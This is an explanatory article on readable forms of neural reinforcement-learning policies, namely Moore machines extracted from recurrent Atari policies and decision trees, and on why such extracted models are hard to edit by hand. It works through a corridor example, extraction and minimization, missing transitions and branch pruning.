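# Readable forms of neural policies (automata and decision trees) and why they are hard to edit

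## Policies, readable models and what it means to edit one

In reinforcement learning and robotics, a policy is a rule that determines an agent's next action from what the agent observes and, in some cases, remembers. Many of the best-performing policies are neural networks, and nobody can read the rule off a network's weights. Researchers have therefore tried to express such policies in simpler forms that people can read, mainly finite-state machines and decision trees. Someone who finds a bad rule in a readable policy might also be able to correct it by hand, without new data or retraining. In 2021 the roboticist Brandon Araki and colleagues wrote that four lines of work on readable models produce models that are hard to change in this way. Judging that claim requires some vocabulary, which a very small task is enough to introduce.

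### A corridor with milk and cereal

Suppose a robot carries a bowl in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. Milk is in cell 1 and cereal is in cell 5. The robot starts in cell 3 and has to fetch the milk first and then the cereal. At each step it moves one cell left or right, but a move into a wall leaves it where it is. It earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the cereal with milk in the bowl, which ends the episode, and nothing at any other step.

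The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple ⟨S, A, P, γ, R⟩. S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking a in s. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. A state has to include everything that affects what happens next. In the corridor, each state therefore pairs the cell number with whether the bowl holds milk, because arriving in cell 5 gives a reward only if there is milk in the bowl.

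A policy π for an MDP assigns an action to every state. Its return is the total reward it collects in an episode, usually discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The best policy for the corridor goes left until it has milk and then goes right. From cell 3 that takes two steps left and four steps right, so the reward arrives on the sixth step, and with γ = 0.9 the return is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

The value of a state is the expected return from following the policy from that state onward. The Q-value of a state and an action is the expected return if the agent takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards. For the robot in cell 3 without milk, the Q-value of "left" is 0.59 and the Q-value of "right" is 0.9⁷, about 0.48, because a step in the wrong direction adds two steps to the route. The difference between the two Q-values measures how much return the robot loses by making that single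 mistake.

Now suppose the robot cannot see into its bowl and observes only the cell number. This is partial observation, meaning that what the agent observes does not determine which state it is in. A rule from cell number to action can no longer solve the task, because in cell 3 the robot must go left on the way to the milk and right on the way back. *Learning to Plan with Logical Automata* (Araki, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2019) reports this problem on an 8 × 8 kitchen grid with the same milk-then-cereal order. A planning network with no record of the goals it had visited completed both in the right order in only 39 percent of 5,000 trials. In another 34 percent, it went to the cereal and never to the milk.

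The usual remedy in neural networks is a recurrent policy, which carries a memory vector, called the hidden state h, from step to step. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018), the network turns the current observation into a feature vector f. It chooses its action from the hidden state, as a = π(h), and computes the next hidden state from f and h, as h′ = δ(f, h). In the corridor, h could be a single number, say 0 before the milk and 1 after it. But a trained network can spread this fact over many continuous coordinates, which is why its memory is so hard to read. Koul and colleagues hypothesize that in many cases the vector still tracks a few discrete concepts.

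### Automata and trees

A finite automaton makes that discreteness explicit. *Representing Formal Languages* (Michalenko, Shah and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a finite set of states, a finite alphabet of input symbols, a starting state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives the next state for every pair of state and symbol. The automaton accepts a string of symbols if it is in an accepting state after the last one. This type of automaton only sorts strings into accepted and rejected, and takes no actions.

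A Moore machine is a finite automaton in which every state has an output. If the outputs are actions, the machine is a policy. The corridor needs a Moore machine with two states, labelled "left" and "right". It starts in "left", the symbol "cell 1" moves it to "right", and every other symbol leaves its state unchanged. Given the observations 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, it produces left, left, right, right, right, right, which are the actions the best policy would take. Nothing in the machine refers to milk, so only someone who knows what is in cell 1 can interpret the "left" state as "no milk yet".

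Machines extracted from a network tend to be larger than necessary, and minimization shrinks them. Suppose the corridor machine had two "right" states, one entered after cell 1 and the other after cell 2, and neither ever led back to "left". No sequence of inputs could make the two behave differently, so merging them would not change the machine's outputs. Koul and colleagues also merge input symbols whose transitions are identical. In the corridor, this would merge cells 2, 3, 4 and 5 into one symbol that means "anywhere but cell 1".

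The merged machine is easier to read but harder to change. Minimization preserves what the machine does now, but not the distinctions a later edit might need. Here it has removed the distinction between the cereal's cell and the empty ones, because the present policy doesn't use it. A new rule such as "turn round at the cereal" would depend on that distinction.

A decision tree policy has no internal states and therefore no memory. Each inner node tests one input feature against a threshold, the result selects a branch, and the leaf at the end of the path gives the action. If the robot can see into its bowl, the corridor needs only one test, which sends the robot right if the milk indicator (0 or 1) is above 0.5 and left otherwise. Silva and colleagues analyse a similar small example, a row of four cells with rewards in the middle two, where a single test of whether the cell number exceeds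 2.5 gives the optimal policy. If the milk indicator is missing from its input, the corridor tree fails for the same reason as any other memoryless rule.

### Training a readable policy and copying a trained one

One of two ways to get a readable policy is to train directly within an interpretable policy class, a family of policies that are readable by construction. Small decision trees are such a family, but their hard yes-or-no tests are poorly suited to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. Silva and colleagues therefore train a differentiable decision tree, which uses smooth weights in place of the tests. After training, they replace the weights with hard thresholds on single features, which gives an ordinary, or crisp, tree.

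Distillation starts from a trained network and builds a simpler model that reproduces its behaviour. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) obtain decision trees this way in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, using a neural policy as the teacher, or oracle. Koul and colleagues turn trained recurrent networks into Moore machines. They started from trained networks because they were unable to train well-performing networks of this discrete kind from scratch on Atari games.

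A copy's fidelity is how often it does what the original does, and it can be a poor guide to the copy's return. For example, a copy of the best corridor policy might differ from it in only one state: in cell 1, with milk in the bowl, the copy pushes left against the wall. The copy agrees with the original on five of the six decisions in the original's trip, a fidelity of 83 percent, but its return is zero because it never leaves cell 1.

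Bastani and colleagues prove that a policy can agree with the oracle more often than another policy and still perform far worse. They construct an MDP with episodes of T steps and two candidate policies. The first disagrees with the oracle on a share of steps that shrinks in proportion to 1/T, but its return is zero. The second disagrees on a share that does not shrink as episodes get longer, but its return is T − α, where α is a constant between 0 and 1. This is within a constant of the oracle's return. The returns differ because the two policies disagree with the oracle in different states, and some states decide the whole episode while others hardly matter.

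Fidelity matters when someone wants to know why the network acts as it does, and return matters when they plan to run the tree in its place. An edit works if it changes behaviour in the way the person intended and leaves it the same elsewhere. Neither measure can establish this. An edit deliberately departs from the original, so it should lower fidelity, and if it gives the agent a new task, return on the old task should fall too.

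### What "interpretable" and "manipulable" mean

Araki and colleagues call policies that pass this test "manipulable", though they narrowed the term's meaning over time. Araki, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2018) gave the broad definition on a conference poster, *Learning to Plan with Logical Automata*. They call a policy interpretable if its structure and weights are directly grounded in a formal language, and manipulable if a human operator can easily modify it to obtain "similar but different policies".

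*Deep Bayesian Nonparametric Learning of Rules and Plans from Demonstrations* (Araki, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2020) calls a policy interpretable if a finite automaton defines the relations between its high-level actions. It calls the policy manipulable if a person can predictably change the learned behaviour by changing the automaton's transitions.

Their automata are easier to edit largely because they are high-level. The input symbols are propositions, which are named true-or-false facts about the environment, such as "the robot has grasped the banana". An automaton like this for the corridor would have a starting state, a state it enters when "the robot has milk" becomes true, and a goal state it enters when "the robot has cereal" becomes true after that. It would not contain the directions left and right, because a planner works out how to reach the automaton's next state from every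 cell. To have the robot get the cereal first, a person swaps the two propositions and the planner finds the new directions. With the two-state Moore machine above, the person would have to work out those directions and change the machine to match.

Undated talk notes, also titled *Learning to Plan with Logical Automata*, distinguish manipulability from compositionality, which means building new policies by combining existing ones. They add that edits can use only the states and propositions already in the automaton, so a person can reorder milk and cereal but cannot add sugar.

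Taken literally, the 2020 definitions exclude decision trees. A tree contains no automaton, so it cannot be manipulable, however easy it is to change. This would make any comparison with trees meaningless. Under a more useful definition, closer to the poster's, a policy is manipulable if its behaviour changes predictably when a person edits its rules, whatever form the rules take.

### The claim of 2021

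Araki and colleagues' remark about the four lines of work takes up two sentences in the related-work section of a journal article that combines their 2019 and 2020 papers. In one, they cite Rodriguez et al. and Koul et al. for "interpretable policy classes" that do not use finite automata, and call these classes "not easily manipulable". In the other, they cite Michalenko et al. and Bastani and Solar-Lezama for approaches that distil models into interpretable forms, "possibly using automata", and call them "difficult to manipulate". No experiment supports either sentence, and Araki and colleagues do not explain what goes wrong when someone tries to manipulate these policies or models. Their 2019 and 2020 papers do not discuss the four works.

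The article's reference list gives "Rodriguez et al." as a 2019 preprint on interpretable reinforcement learning with differentiable decision trees. That work appeared in 2020 under its present title, with Silva as first author and Rodriguez Jimenez as third. "Bastani and Solar-Lezama" is the 2018 paper on policy extraction, and the reference list omits its second author, Pu.

The grouping is also wrong in two places. The method of Koul and colleagues is listed among those that don't use finite automata, but its purpose is to produce a Moore machine, which is a finite automaton. It also starts from a trained network, so it belongs with distillation, not with policy classes.

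The other mistake concerns Michalenko and colleagues, who do not study policies. They trained recurrent networks on about 500 regular languages, the sets of strings that finite automata can recognise, to decide whether a given string belongs to the language. The networks do not act in an environment. The word "distil" also fits loosely, because the researchers compare a network's hidden states with an automaton they already have, and they contrast this with extracting an automaton from the network.

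So the claim is best taken as the informed opinion of researchers who were presenting a rival method. It may well be right, but none of the four works aimed to produce policies for people to edit. Bastani and colleagues wanted policies whose safety they could verify, Koul and colleagues wanted to understand how networks use memory, Michalenko and colleagues wanted to explain how networks represent grammar, and Silva and colleagues wanted trees that people could follow as decision aids. We have to examine the models themselves to learn whether they are hard to edit, and why.

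### Four questions to put to an edit

"Hard to manipulate" can cover several different failures, and four questions help to tell them apart. The questions were grouped for this reference and do not appear as a set in any of the papers.

A person can edit a model only if they can tell what its symbols stand for. The meaning of "the robot has milk" is clear from the words, and anyone with a map of the corridor can interpret "cell 1". The machines of Koul and colleagues take as input discrete codes, strings of −1, 0 and +1 that compress the features the network computed from an image. Somebody has to work out afterwards what each code corresponds to, and some codes may have no short description.

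Editing a distilled tree changes behavior only if the tree chooses the actions. The tree may serve only as an explanation while the network goes on choosing them. Koul and colleagues make a related complaint that in earlier work on extracting machines from recurrent networks, the machine was separate from the network and served only as a proxy for it. In a 2019 study by Araki and colleagues, one of the comparison networks learned a readable table of transitions but did not use it for planning. When they edited the table, the network kept attempting the old task.

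The effect of an edit depends on how many situations the edited part covers and which of them the agent encounters. In the corridor tree, the leaf "left" covers every cell in which the robot has no milk, so changing that leaf changes the action in all of them. To change the action in cell 4 alone, a person has to add a test. Similarly, the "right" state in the corridor's Moore machine covers the whole trip from milk to cereal, so an exception for one cell requires splitting the state. A robot that starts in cell 3 never stands in cell 4 without milk, so a new rule for that situation would have no visible effect on its behavior.

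Changing one rule in a decision tree does not adjust the others. Suppose that the order of milk and cereal no longer matters, and a person decides that a robot starting in cell 4 should take the cereal first because it is in the next cell. They add one rule to the tree: in cell 4 without milk, go right. The robot steps into cell 5 and takes the cereal. The old rule for cell 5 without milk then sends it left, the new rule sends it right again, and it moves between the two cells forever. Each rule looks sensible when read alone, and the new one works as intended in cell 4, but the others still fit the old task. Further training could repair them, though it could also undo the edit. A planner that works from an edited automaton, by contrast, recomputes the action in every cell, provided that the automaton has a state for "cereal but no milk yet".

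## Koul et al.: Moore machines extracted from recurrent Atari policies

Koul and colleagues take a recurrent network that plays an Atari video game and extract a Moore machine that can also play it. For Pong, the machine can have as few as three states and still win every point. Even a machine this small is hard to edit because of how Koul and colleagues build it.

### From a network to a table of transitions

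The method, quantized bottleneck insertion, begins with an ordinary trained policy. In the Atari experiments, the policy receives one 80 × 80-pixel greyscale frame at each step. Four convolutional layers turn the frame into the feature vector f, and a recurrent layer with 32 units updates the hidden state h.

Koul and colleagues run this policy, record the values of f and h, and train one autoencoder on the features and another on the hidden states. An autoencoder consists of an encoder E, which turns an input into a code, and a decoder D, which tries to rebuild the input from the code. Here a rounding step between the two limits every number in the code to −1, 0 or 1. For an input x, the output is therefore

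b(x) = D(quantize(E(x))).

The usual activation function for values between −1 and 1 is tanh. It is steep around zero, so a network that uses it has difficulty learning to produce the code value 0. Koul and colleagues use this function instead:

φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x)

Its slope at zero is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, and it approaches −1 and 1 further out. After rounding to the nearest level, it gives 0 for every x between about −0.8 and 0.8, while tanh would do so only between about −0.55 and 0.55. Rounding also blocks gradient descent, because a small change in the input usually leaves the output unchanged. Koul and colleagues explain on a conference poster that they treat the slope of the rounding step as 1 during training, which is called the straight-through estimator.

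For the Atari games, the autoencoders needed more varied data than the policy's own play provided. Koul and colleagues let the policy play for a random number of steps and then mixed in random actions at a rate of 30 percent. The codes have 64 or 128 numbers for the hidden state and 100 or 400 for the features. A code of 64 three-valued numbers can take about 3 × 10³⁰ different values, but a policy produces only a tiny fraction of them when it plays.

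Koul and colleagues then insert the two autoencoders into the network. One carries the features to the recurrent layer, and the other carries the hidden state from each step to the next. If both rebuilt their inputs perfectly, the network would behave exactly as before. But the features and hidden state now pass through codes with finitely many values, so the network works like a Moore machine, with a neural network computing the transitions. They call it a Moore machine network.

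In practice the autoencoders make errors that can lower the score. Koul and colleagues then fine-tune the new network on recorded play by the original network. They train it to match the original's whole probability distribution over actions, which they found much more stable than training it to pick the same action.

To get a machine, they run the fine-tuned network and record the previous memory code, the observation code, the new memory code and the action at every step. Each distinct memory code becomes a state and each distinct observation code becomes an input symbol. With p states and q symbols, the transition table has p × q entries, and they fill in the transitions that occurred. Finally, they minimize the machine.

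This procedure gives a fairly good answer to one of the four questions about edits, whether an edit changes the thing that acts. The finished table can replace the recurrent layer, and Koul and colleagues report game scores for their minimized machines. Changing an entry and running the table will therefore change how the game goes. The table can't replace the whole network, because every frame still has to pass through the convolutional layers and an encoder before the machine has a symbol to look up.

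### Tests with known answers

Before Atari, Koul and colleagues tried the method on tasks for which they knew the smallest possible machine. One group of tasks, the Mode Counter environments, has four hidden modes and one action for each. The agent earns a reward of 1 at the end of an episode if its action matched the mode at every step. It observes only a number between 0 and 1, which sometimes reveals the mode and is otherwise noise.

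In a version called Amnesia, every observation reveals the mode, so the agent needs no memory. In Blind, observations never reveal the mode, but the modes follow a fixed sequence, so the agent can succeed by counting steps. In Tracker, only the first observation of each new mode is informative, so the agent has to remember the mode and count how long it has lasted.

Koul and colleagues extracted four machines for each version, using different code lengths. Eleven of the twelve were exactly the known minimal machine for their version. The machine for Blind, for example, has ten states and a single input symbol, so a reader can immediately see that the policy ignores its observations. The exception, extracted from Tracker with the shortest codes, was right 98 percent of the time but had 50 states when ten were enough.

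The paper's results list a Blind machine with five states before minimization and ten after, which is clearly a misprint because minimization can't add states. A copy of the readme for the researchers' code, Ecosyste.ms' *Moore Machine Networks (MMN)*, lists the first number as 15.

The other group of tasks is the seven Tomita grammars, a common benchmark of simple languages made up of strings of 0s and 1s. The agent reads a string and earns a reward for correctly accepting or rejecting it at the last symbol. Michalenko and colleagues compared recurrent networks with minimal automata on this kind of task. With memory codes of 16 numbers, six of the seven extracted machines matched the known minimal ones.

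An extracted machine that is slightly inaccurate can have many times more states than the rule requires, and an editor would have to work through all the extra ones. For the fifth grammar, a machine built with codes of eight numbers had 115 states and was 96 percent accurate, while one built with longer codes had four states and made no errors on the test strings. The sixth grammar accepts a string if the difference between its numbers of 1s and 0s is a multiple of three. Three states are enough, one for each remainder, but the extracted machines had 11 and 12 states and made errors on 1 or 2 percent of strings.

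When the extraction succeeds, the result can be easy to edit. The fourth grammar accepts every string that doesn't contain three 0s in a row. Its minimal machine has four states. Three of them track whether the string so far ends in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s, and the fourth means that three 0s in a row have occurred. The machine never leaves this fourth state, and it rejects any string that ends there. To forbid two 0s in a row instead, a person can redirect one transition, so that a 0 in the "one 0" state leads to the rejecting state. The edited machine classifies every possible string correctly under the new rule.

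This edit works because 0 and 1, unlike the symbols in the Atari machines, have a meaning that doesn't depend on any network. It also helps that this machine has only eight transitions and that random strings of up to 50 symbols are likely to use all of them, which isn't true of the Atari machines.

### Six Atari games

Koul and colleagues extracted machines for deterministic versions of six games, in which the same sequence of actions always produces the same sequence of screens. The table gives the results for codes with 64 numbers for memory and 100 for observations. Minimization left the score unchanged in all six games.

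| Game | Score of the original network | Score of the machine | States and symbols before minimization | States and symbols after minimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 380 and 374 | 4 and 12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 49 and 1 | 33 and 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 and 1,167 | 13 and 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 and 1,874 | 8 and 30 |
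| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,335 | 1,495 and 1,502 | 8 and 29 |

The results for Pong hardly depend on the code lengths. All four extractions gave machines with three or four states and 10 to 12 symbols, and all scored 21. Koul and colleagues also found that each symbol leads to the same state whatever state the machine is in. They concluded that the Pong policy doesn't use its memory and maps each observation directly to an action.

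The Bowling and Freeway machines each have a single input symbol, so they ignore the screen. In Freeway, the policy presses "up" at every step. In Bowling, it runs through an opening sequence of actions and then repeats a loop, which Koul and colleagues say is not obvious from watching it play. A person could change, say, the twelfth button press in the Bowling machine, but they couldn't add a rule such as "steer left if the ball drifts right", because the machine has no symbol for where the ball is.

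The score fell most in Breakout, from 773 for the original network to between 377 and 423 for the four machines. This is largely because the extracted policy doesn't press the fire button after clearing the first board, which it must do to continue, so the game times out. Koul and colleagues found that the autoencoders reconstruct their inputs poorly in such rare situations, and they attribute the lower scores in both Breakout and Space Invaders to this. An autoencoder is trained to keep its total error over the recorded data low, so a situation that hardly ever occurs has little influence on the code, even when the score depends heavily on it.

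This fault would be an ideal case for an edit because the missing rule, to press fire when the board is empty, is obvious. But adding the rule requires a symbol that stands only for an empty board. If the encoder gives that screen the same code as another screen, the rule would apply to both. Koul and colleagues suggest looking for better ways to train the autoencoders, so that the codes keep critical information about rare moments. They don't propose a correction by hand.

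### An attempted edit of the Pong machine

The smallest Pong machine has ten symbols and three states, one for each action (do nothing, press right and fire, or press left and fire). The current state makes no difference, so the policy is ten rules of the form "on this symbol, take this action".

Suppose a person wants the paddle to stay still whenever the ball is in the opponent's half of the screen. They need to find the rules that cover such screens and change the action in each to "do nothing". Finding the rules is the first difficulty, because each symbol stands for many observation codes that are hard to interpret. This machine had 372 codes before minimization, so each of the ten remaining symbols covers about 37 on average. Each code is a string of 400 numbers, none of which is labeled as referring to a ball or a paddle.

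The person could play back some games and save the frames that produce each symbol, but they would probably find that the frames for one symbol have little in common. Minimization groups the codes by how the present policy responds to them, regardless of where the ball is. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) observed the same thing with states in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*. In Pong, frames that look quite different to a person lead into the same state of the minimized machine. If one symbol covers both a ball in the far half and a ball about to reach the paddle, the edit will stop the paddle in both cases and lose points.

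A rule about the ball's direction would be even harder, because a single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving and a machine that doesn't use memory can't compare frames.

It would make more sense to edit the unminimized machine. With 372 separate codes, a patient person could look at the frames behind each one, write down where the ball is, and change only the intended entries. But they would still know each code only by examples. The convolutional network and the encoder determine which other frames get the same code, and the table doesn't show which ones do.

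Koul and colleagues write that they "have not yet attempted a full semantic analysis" of the states and observations for any Atari game. They call attaching meaning to these symbols an important direction for future work, and say it will require new tools for visualization and interaction. They expect it to be difficult for policies of even moderate complexity. They could still use the machines to answer the question they had asked, which was whether a policy uses its memory, its observations or both, because the pattern of the transitions was enough. To edit a rule, someone would also need to know what its states and observations mean.

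### Transitions that nobody recorded

Even if someone labelled every symbol in the unminimized Pong machine correctly, the table would still contain only transitions that occurred during the policy's usual play. An edit makes the policy play differently.

The corridor robot's machine has two states, "left" and "right", and five input symbols, one for each cell, so the full table has ten entries. In a recorded trip from cell 3, the robot observes cells 3, 2 and 1 in the "left" state and cells 2, 3 and 4 in the "right" state. The episode ends when it reaches cell 5, before it has to choose another action, so the trip fills six entries and leaves four empty. To make the robot visit the cereal before the milk, a person changes the entry for cell 3 in the "left" state so that the robot turns right at the start. It walks through cell 4, for which the table has an entry, and reaches cell 5 without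 milk, so the episode doesn't end. The table has no entry for cell 5, so the machine can't continue.

*Componentwise Automata Learning for System Integration (Extended Version)* (2025) gives the standard terms for this difference. A Moore machine is complete if every state has a transition for every input symbol, and partial otherwise. The machines Koul and colleagues extracted from recordings are partial, with large gaps. A complete table for their Pong machine with 380 states and 374 symbols would have 142,120 entries. Danesh and colleagues extracted a similar Pong machine, with 383 states and 369 symbols, in which no state had more than one possible successor. If each state had met only one symbol, the recordings would have filled about 0.3 percent of its table.

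An edit to such a machine can lead to a missing transition almost immediately. If the paddle stays still where it used to move, the next frame shows it somewhere it has never been at that point in the game. The encoder might give this frame a code that isn't among the 374, in which case the table has no column for it, or a familiar code that never occurred in the current state, in which case the entry is empty. The random actions in the training data may help the encoder produce a sensible code for the new frame, but they don't fill in the table, because Koul and colleagues built it from the fine-tuned network's own runs.

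The number of symbols in the small Pong machine suggests that minimization doesn't remove all of the gaps in the transition table. The machine has three states and ten symbols, and each symbol leads to one fixed state, whatever the current state. If the table were complete, any two symbols that lead to the same state would have identical transitions, and Koul and colleagues would have merged them, leaving one symbol per state. This is what happened in Amnesia, where the policy also needs no memory and the minimal machine has four states and four symbols. In the Pong machine, symbols that lead to the same state can differ only in which entries are missing, so at least seven of the table's 30 entries must be empty if the merging worked as described.

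Koul and colleagues minimize the machine with a method that Paull and Unger published in 1959 for machines with unspecified entries. It can merge two states as long as their recorded entries don't contradict each other. The merged state has the entries of both, so any gaps this fills are filled with guesses, which are transitions that the network never made from one of the original states. In a deterministic game, these guesses do no harm as long as nobody edits the machine, because it never needs them.

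Guessed entries may do harm in other environments even without an edit. The readme for the researchers' code, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, lists more results where the score falls after minimization. It drops from 198 to 115 on Lunar Lander, which involves landing a spacecraft, and from about −74 to −89 on Acrobot, which involves swinging up a jointed arm. Both tasks involve chance, so new episodes can contain combinations missing from the recordings, and guessed entries are a plausible cause of the drop. On the Atari game Chopper Command, the score falls from 4,000 to 1,890, and the readme gives no reason.

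### Filling the gaps and naming the symbols

A network can compute a response to any input, so one remedy is to fill in the missing entries by running it. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) does this for partially observable decision problems, or POMDPs. It groups the hidden states of a recurrent policy into a finite set of memory nodes, then runs the network once for every pair of node and observation. The result is a finite-state controller, which is like a Moore machine except that its action can also depend on the current observation. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) runs a network on chosen strings until every state of the machine has a transition for every symbol.

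Both approaches depend on a list of all the input symbols. For the Pong machine, running the network on all 142,120 pairs of known states and known symbols would not be a large computation. But an edited policy can also produce new symbols, and a code of 100 three-valued numbers has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible values. The filled-in entries would also record how the old policy responds to situations it never used to get into, and those responses may be useless after an edit. In the corridor, the old policy goes left from cell 5 to fetch the milk if it doesn't have it, which happens to suit the new task, but there is no reason to expect the same in Pong.

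An editor would at least benefit from knowing why a table entry is empty. *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies* (2024) marks observation sequences that can never occur in the environment differently from those that can occur but for which the given policy specifies no action. An editor can ignore the impossible sequences whatever the edit, but an edited policy can get stuck on the others. A table made from recordings, like that of Koul and colleagues, leaves both kinds of entry blank.

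The problem of unnamed symbols does not arise for inputs that already have names. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) applies bottleneck insertion to problems with a short list of observations, such as "blue". Only the hidden state needs an autoencoder, so people can read the controllers' inputs, but the memory nodes are still codes. In *Program Machine Policy* (2023), each mode of the policy is a short program that people can read, and a neural network decides which program runs next. To make these decisions readable too, the paper extracts a state machine with the method of Koul and colleagues. Here the states have a clear meaning, but the conditions for moving between them are quantized codes of what the agent observes. An editor could therefore understand each program without knowing when the policy will switch to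 it.

Newer work still focuses on extraction. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts the quantized bottleneck so that the network chooses directly among a fixed number of memory states, which lets the user set the controller's size in advance. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) extracts controllers small enough for mathematical proofs, but cautions that a proof about the controller applies to the network only under additional conditions. Edits call for the same caution, because changing an extracted table does not change the network's weights.

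Carr and colleagues come closest to asking what to do when an extracted policy is wrong. They combine the controller with a formal model of the environment and use a model checker, a program that determines whether a system meets a specification, to test requirements such as "reach the goal with a probability of at least 0.9". If the controller fails, the model checker identifies the critical situations. A person could in principle correct the controller's entries for those situations by hand, but Carr and colleagues either extract the controller from the network again with more memory or use the failures to generate new data and retrain the network.

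## Danesh et al.: cutting branches out of the extracted machines

Two of the three researchers who extracted the Atari machines, Anurag Koul and Alan Fern, later studied them again with new co-authors. The minimized machines had shown whether a policy uses its memory or the screen at all, but not how objects on the screen affect its next action. The first version of the new paper, *Understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020), compares minimization to writing the shortest possible program for a task, which works but is hard for other people to follow.

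Danesh and colleagues therefore start from the unminimized machine and simplify it in ways that keep its decisions visible. They then cut branches from it and replay the game to see whether the score changes. They do this to understand the policies, but it is also the closest thing to an editing experiment on these machines.

### What minimization hides

In Bowling, as in Pong, a single state of the minimized machine covers frames that look quite different to a person. Danesh and colleagues show four such frames.

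In the Ms. Pac-Man example, one state of the minimized machine covers four situations: early in the game, with plenty left to eat and some ghosts not yet out; mid-game with no ghost nearby; mid-game with a ghost very close; and near the end, when little is left to eat. Because they share a state, the machine takes the same action in all four. Someone who changed that action to escape the nearby ghost would also change it in the other three.

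Minimization can also make a policy look more responsive than it is. Danesh and colleagues call a state a decision point if the next state depends on the observation. Before minimization, their Boxing machine has 1,097 states and no decision points, so it goes through the same states whatever is on the screen. The minimized version has 14 states, all of them decision points.

For example, suppose the corridor robot solves the task by counting two steps left and then four steps right. Its machine has a new state for each step, and each state has only one successor, so there are no decision points. During the trip, the robot observes cells 3, 2, 1, 2, 3 and 4. If minimization merges all the "left" states, the merged state must lead back to itself after cell 2 and to a "right" state after cell 1. The merged state is now a decision point, and a reader would conclude that the robot turns round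 because it sees cell 1, when it was only counting steps.

### Simplifying the drawing

Danesh and colleagues use four reductions that make the full machine easier to draw without changing its behaviour. The sequence reduction replaces a run of states without branches with a single dotted arrow, labelled with the number of steps. Some sequences contain loops that the machine goes round only once per visit, and loop unrolling turns these into ordinary steps that the sequence reduction can replace. The parallel reduction replaces several arrows between the same two states, each with a different input symbol, with one arrow labelled with the number of symbols. The startup and termination reduction collapses the periods at the beginning and end of an episode when the agent's actions have no effect. A person has to mark where these periods begin and end.

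The states that remain are the decision points. The Pong machine shrinks from 384 states to a diagram with one decision point, state 197, where three loops begin. The paper lists two decision points for Pong. The other may belong to the startup or termination period, since collapsing these periods in Ms. Pac-Man cuts the decision points from 34 to 19.

The simplified diagram is better for editing than a minimized machine because each arrow still corresponds to particular entries in the original table. A person can look up the frames behind an entry and change that entry without affecting unrelated situations.

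### What a branch responds to

The input symbols are still unreadable codes. To find out what makes the machine take one branch rather than another, Danesh and colleagues take two frames that send it different ways from the same decision point and look for the pixels responsible for the difference between their codes. They call this method differential saliency, and in the abstract of the version published in 2021 they call it an attention tool.

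Let f be one of the numbers in the code, taken just before the encoder rounds it to −1, 0 or 1. For each f that ends up with different rounded values in the two frames, the method gives pixel i the score

Sᵢ[f](o₁, o₂) = (o₁ᵢ − o₂ᵢ) × (average of ∂f/∂oᵢ on the straight line from o₂ to o₁).

This is an existing technique called integrated gradients, which normally compares an image with a neutral baseline, such as a blank screen. Here the second frame serves as the baseline. The pixel scores add up to the whole difference between the frames:

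Σᵢ Sᵢ[f](o₁, o₂) = f(o₁) − f(o₂).

The final map averages the sizes of these scores over all the code numbers that differ. A pixel that is the same in both frames always scores zero.

Rounding can turn a small difference between frames into a different symbol. If f is 0.52 in one frame and 0.48 in the other, the rounded values are 1 and 0, so the machine may take a different branch even though the pixel scores add up to only 0.04.

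Something like this happens in Pong, where the policy wins every point with much the same "kill shot". The machine passes through state 197 once per round, or point. Danesh and colleagues compared a frame that leads from there to state 275 with one that leads to state 352. The frames are almost identical, and the map highlights the area around the ball and the tips of the paddles. The branch separates even rounds from odd ones, in which the ball starts from a very slightly different position. There is no obvious reason to play them differently, although the highlighting makes it look as if the policy chooses its shot by watching the ball.

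### Cutting branches and replaying the game

To test whether such branches matter, Danesh and colleagues remove them, a procedure they call functional pruning. Their appendix describes it as follows:

1. Run the machine several times and count how often it takes each branch.
2. Go through the machine from its starting state to the first decision point.
3. Remove the branch that the machine takes least often. If an observation would have selected that branch, send the machine down the most frequent branch instead.
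4. Replay the game. If the score gets worse, restore the branch. Otherwise, leave it out.
5. Try the next least frequent branch, and then move on to the next decision point.

The main text allows the score to fall by up to a set tolerance in step 4. The pseudocode in the appendix doesn't quite match this description. It tries cutting only the least frequent branch at each decision point, tests each cut on the original machine, and makes all the successful cuts together at the end. That would have left two of the three Pong branches in place, so the published results presumably come from the procedure in the list. Testing each cut separately can also miss damage that the cuts do together, for instance if each branch makes up for the loss of the other.

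The table shows the results for seven deterministic Atari games and three control tasks that involve chance. Lunar Lander appears twice because Danesh and colleagues extracted two machines with different code lengths.

| Task | Decision points before pruning | Decision points after pruning | Score before pruning | Score after pruning | Decision points if minimized instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
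| Pong | 2 | 0 | 21 | 21 | 4 |
| Bowling | 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 3 |
| Boxing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 14 |
| Breakout | 5 | 0 | 404 | 404 | 11 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 34 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,080 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 18 | 0 | 2,580 | 2,580 | 17 |
| Space Invaders | 35 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 | 11 |
| CartPole | 6 | 2 | 500 | 500 | 2 |
| Acrobot | 9 | 2 | −77.1 | −80.7 | 3 |
| Lunar Lander, shorter codes | 195 | 184 | 180.5 | 172.2 | 41 |
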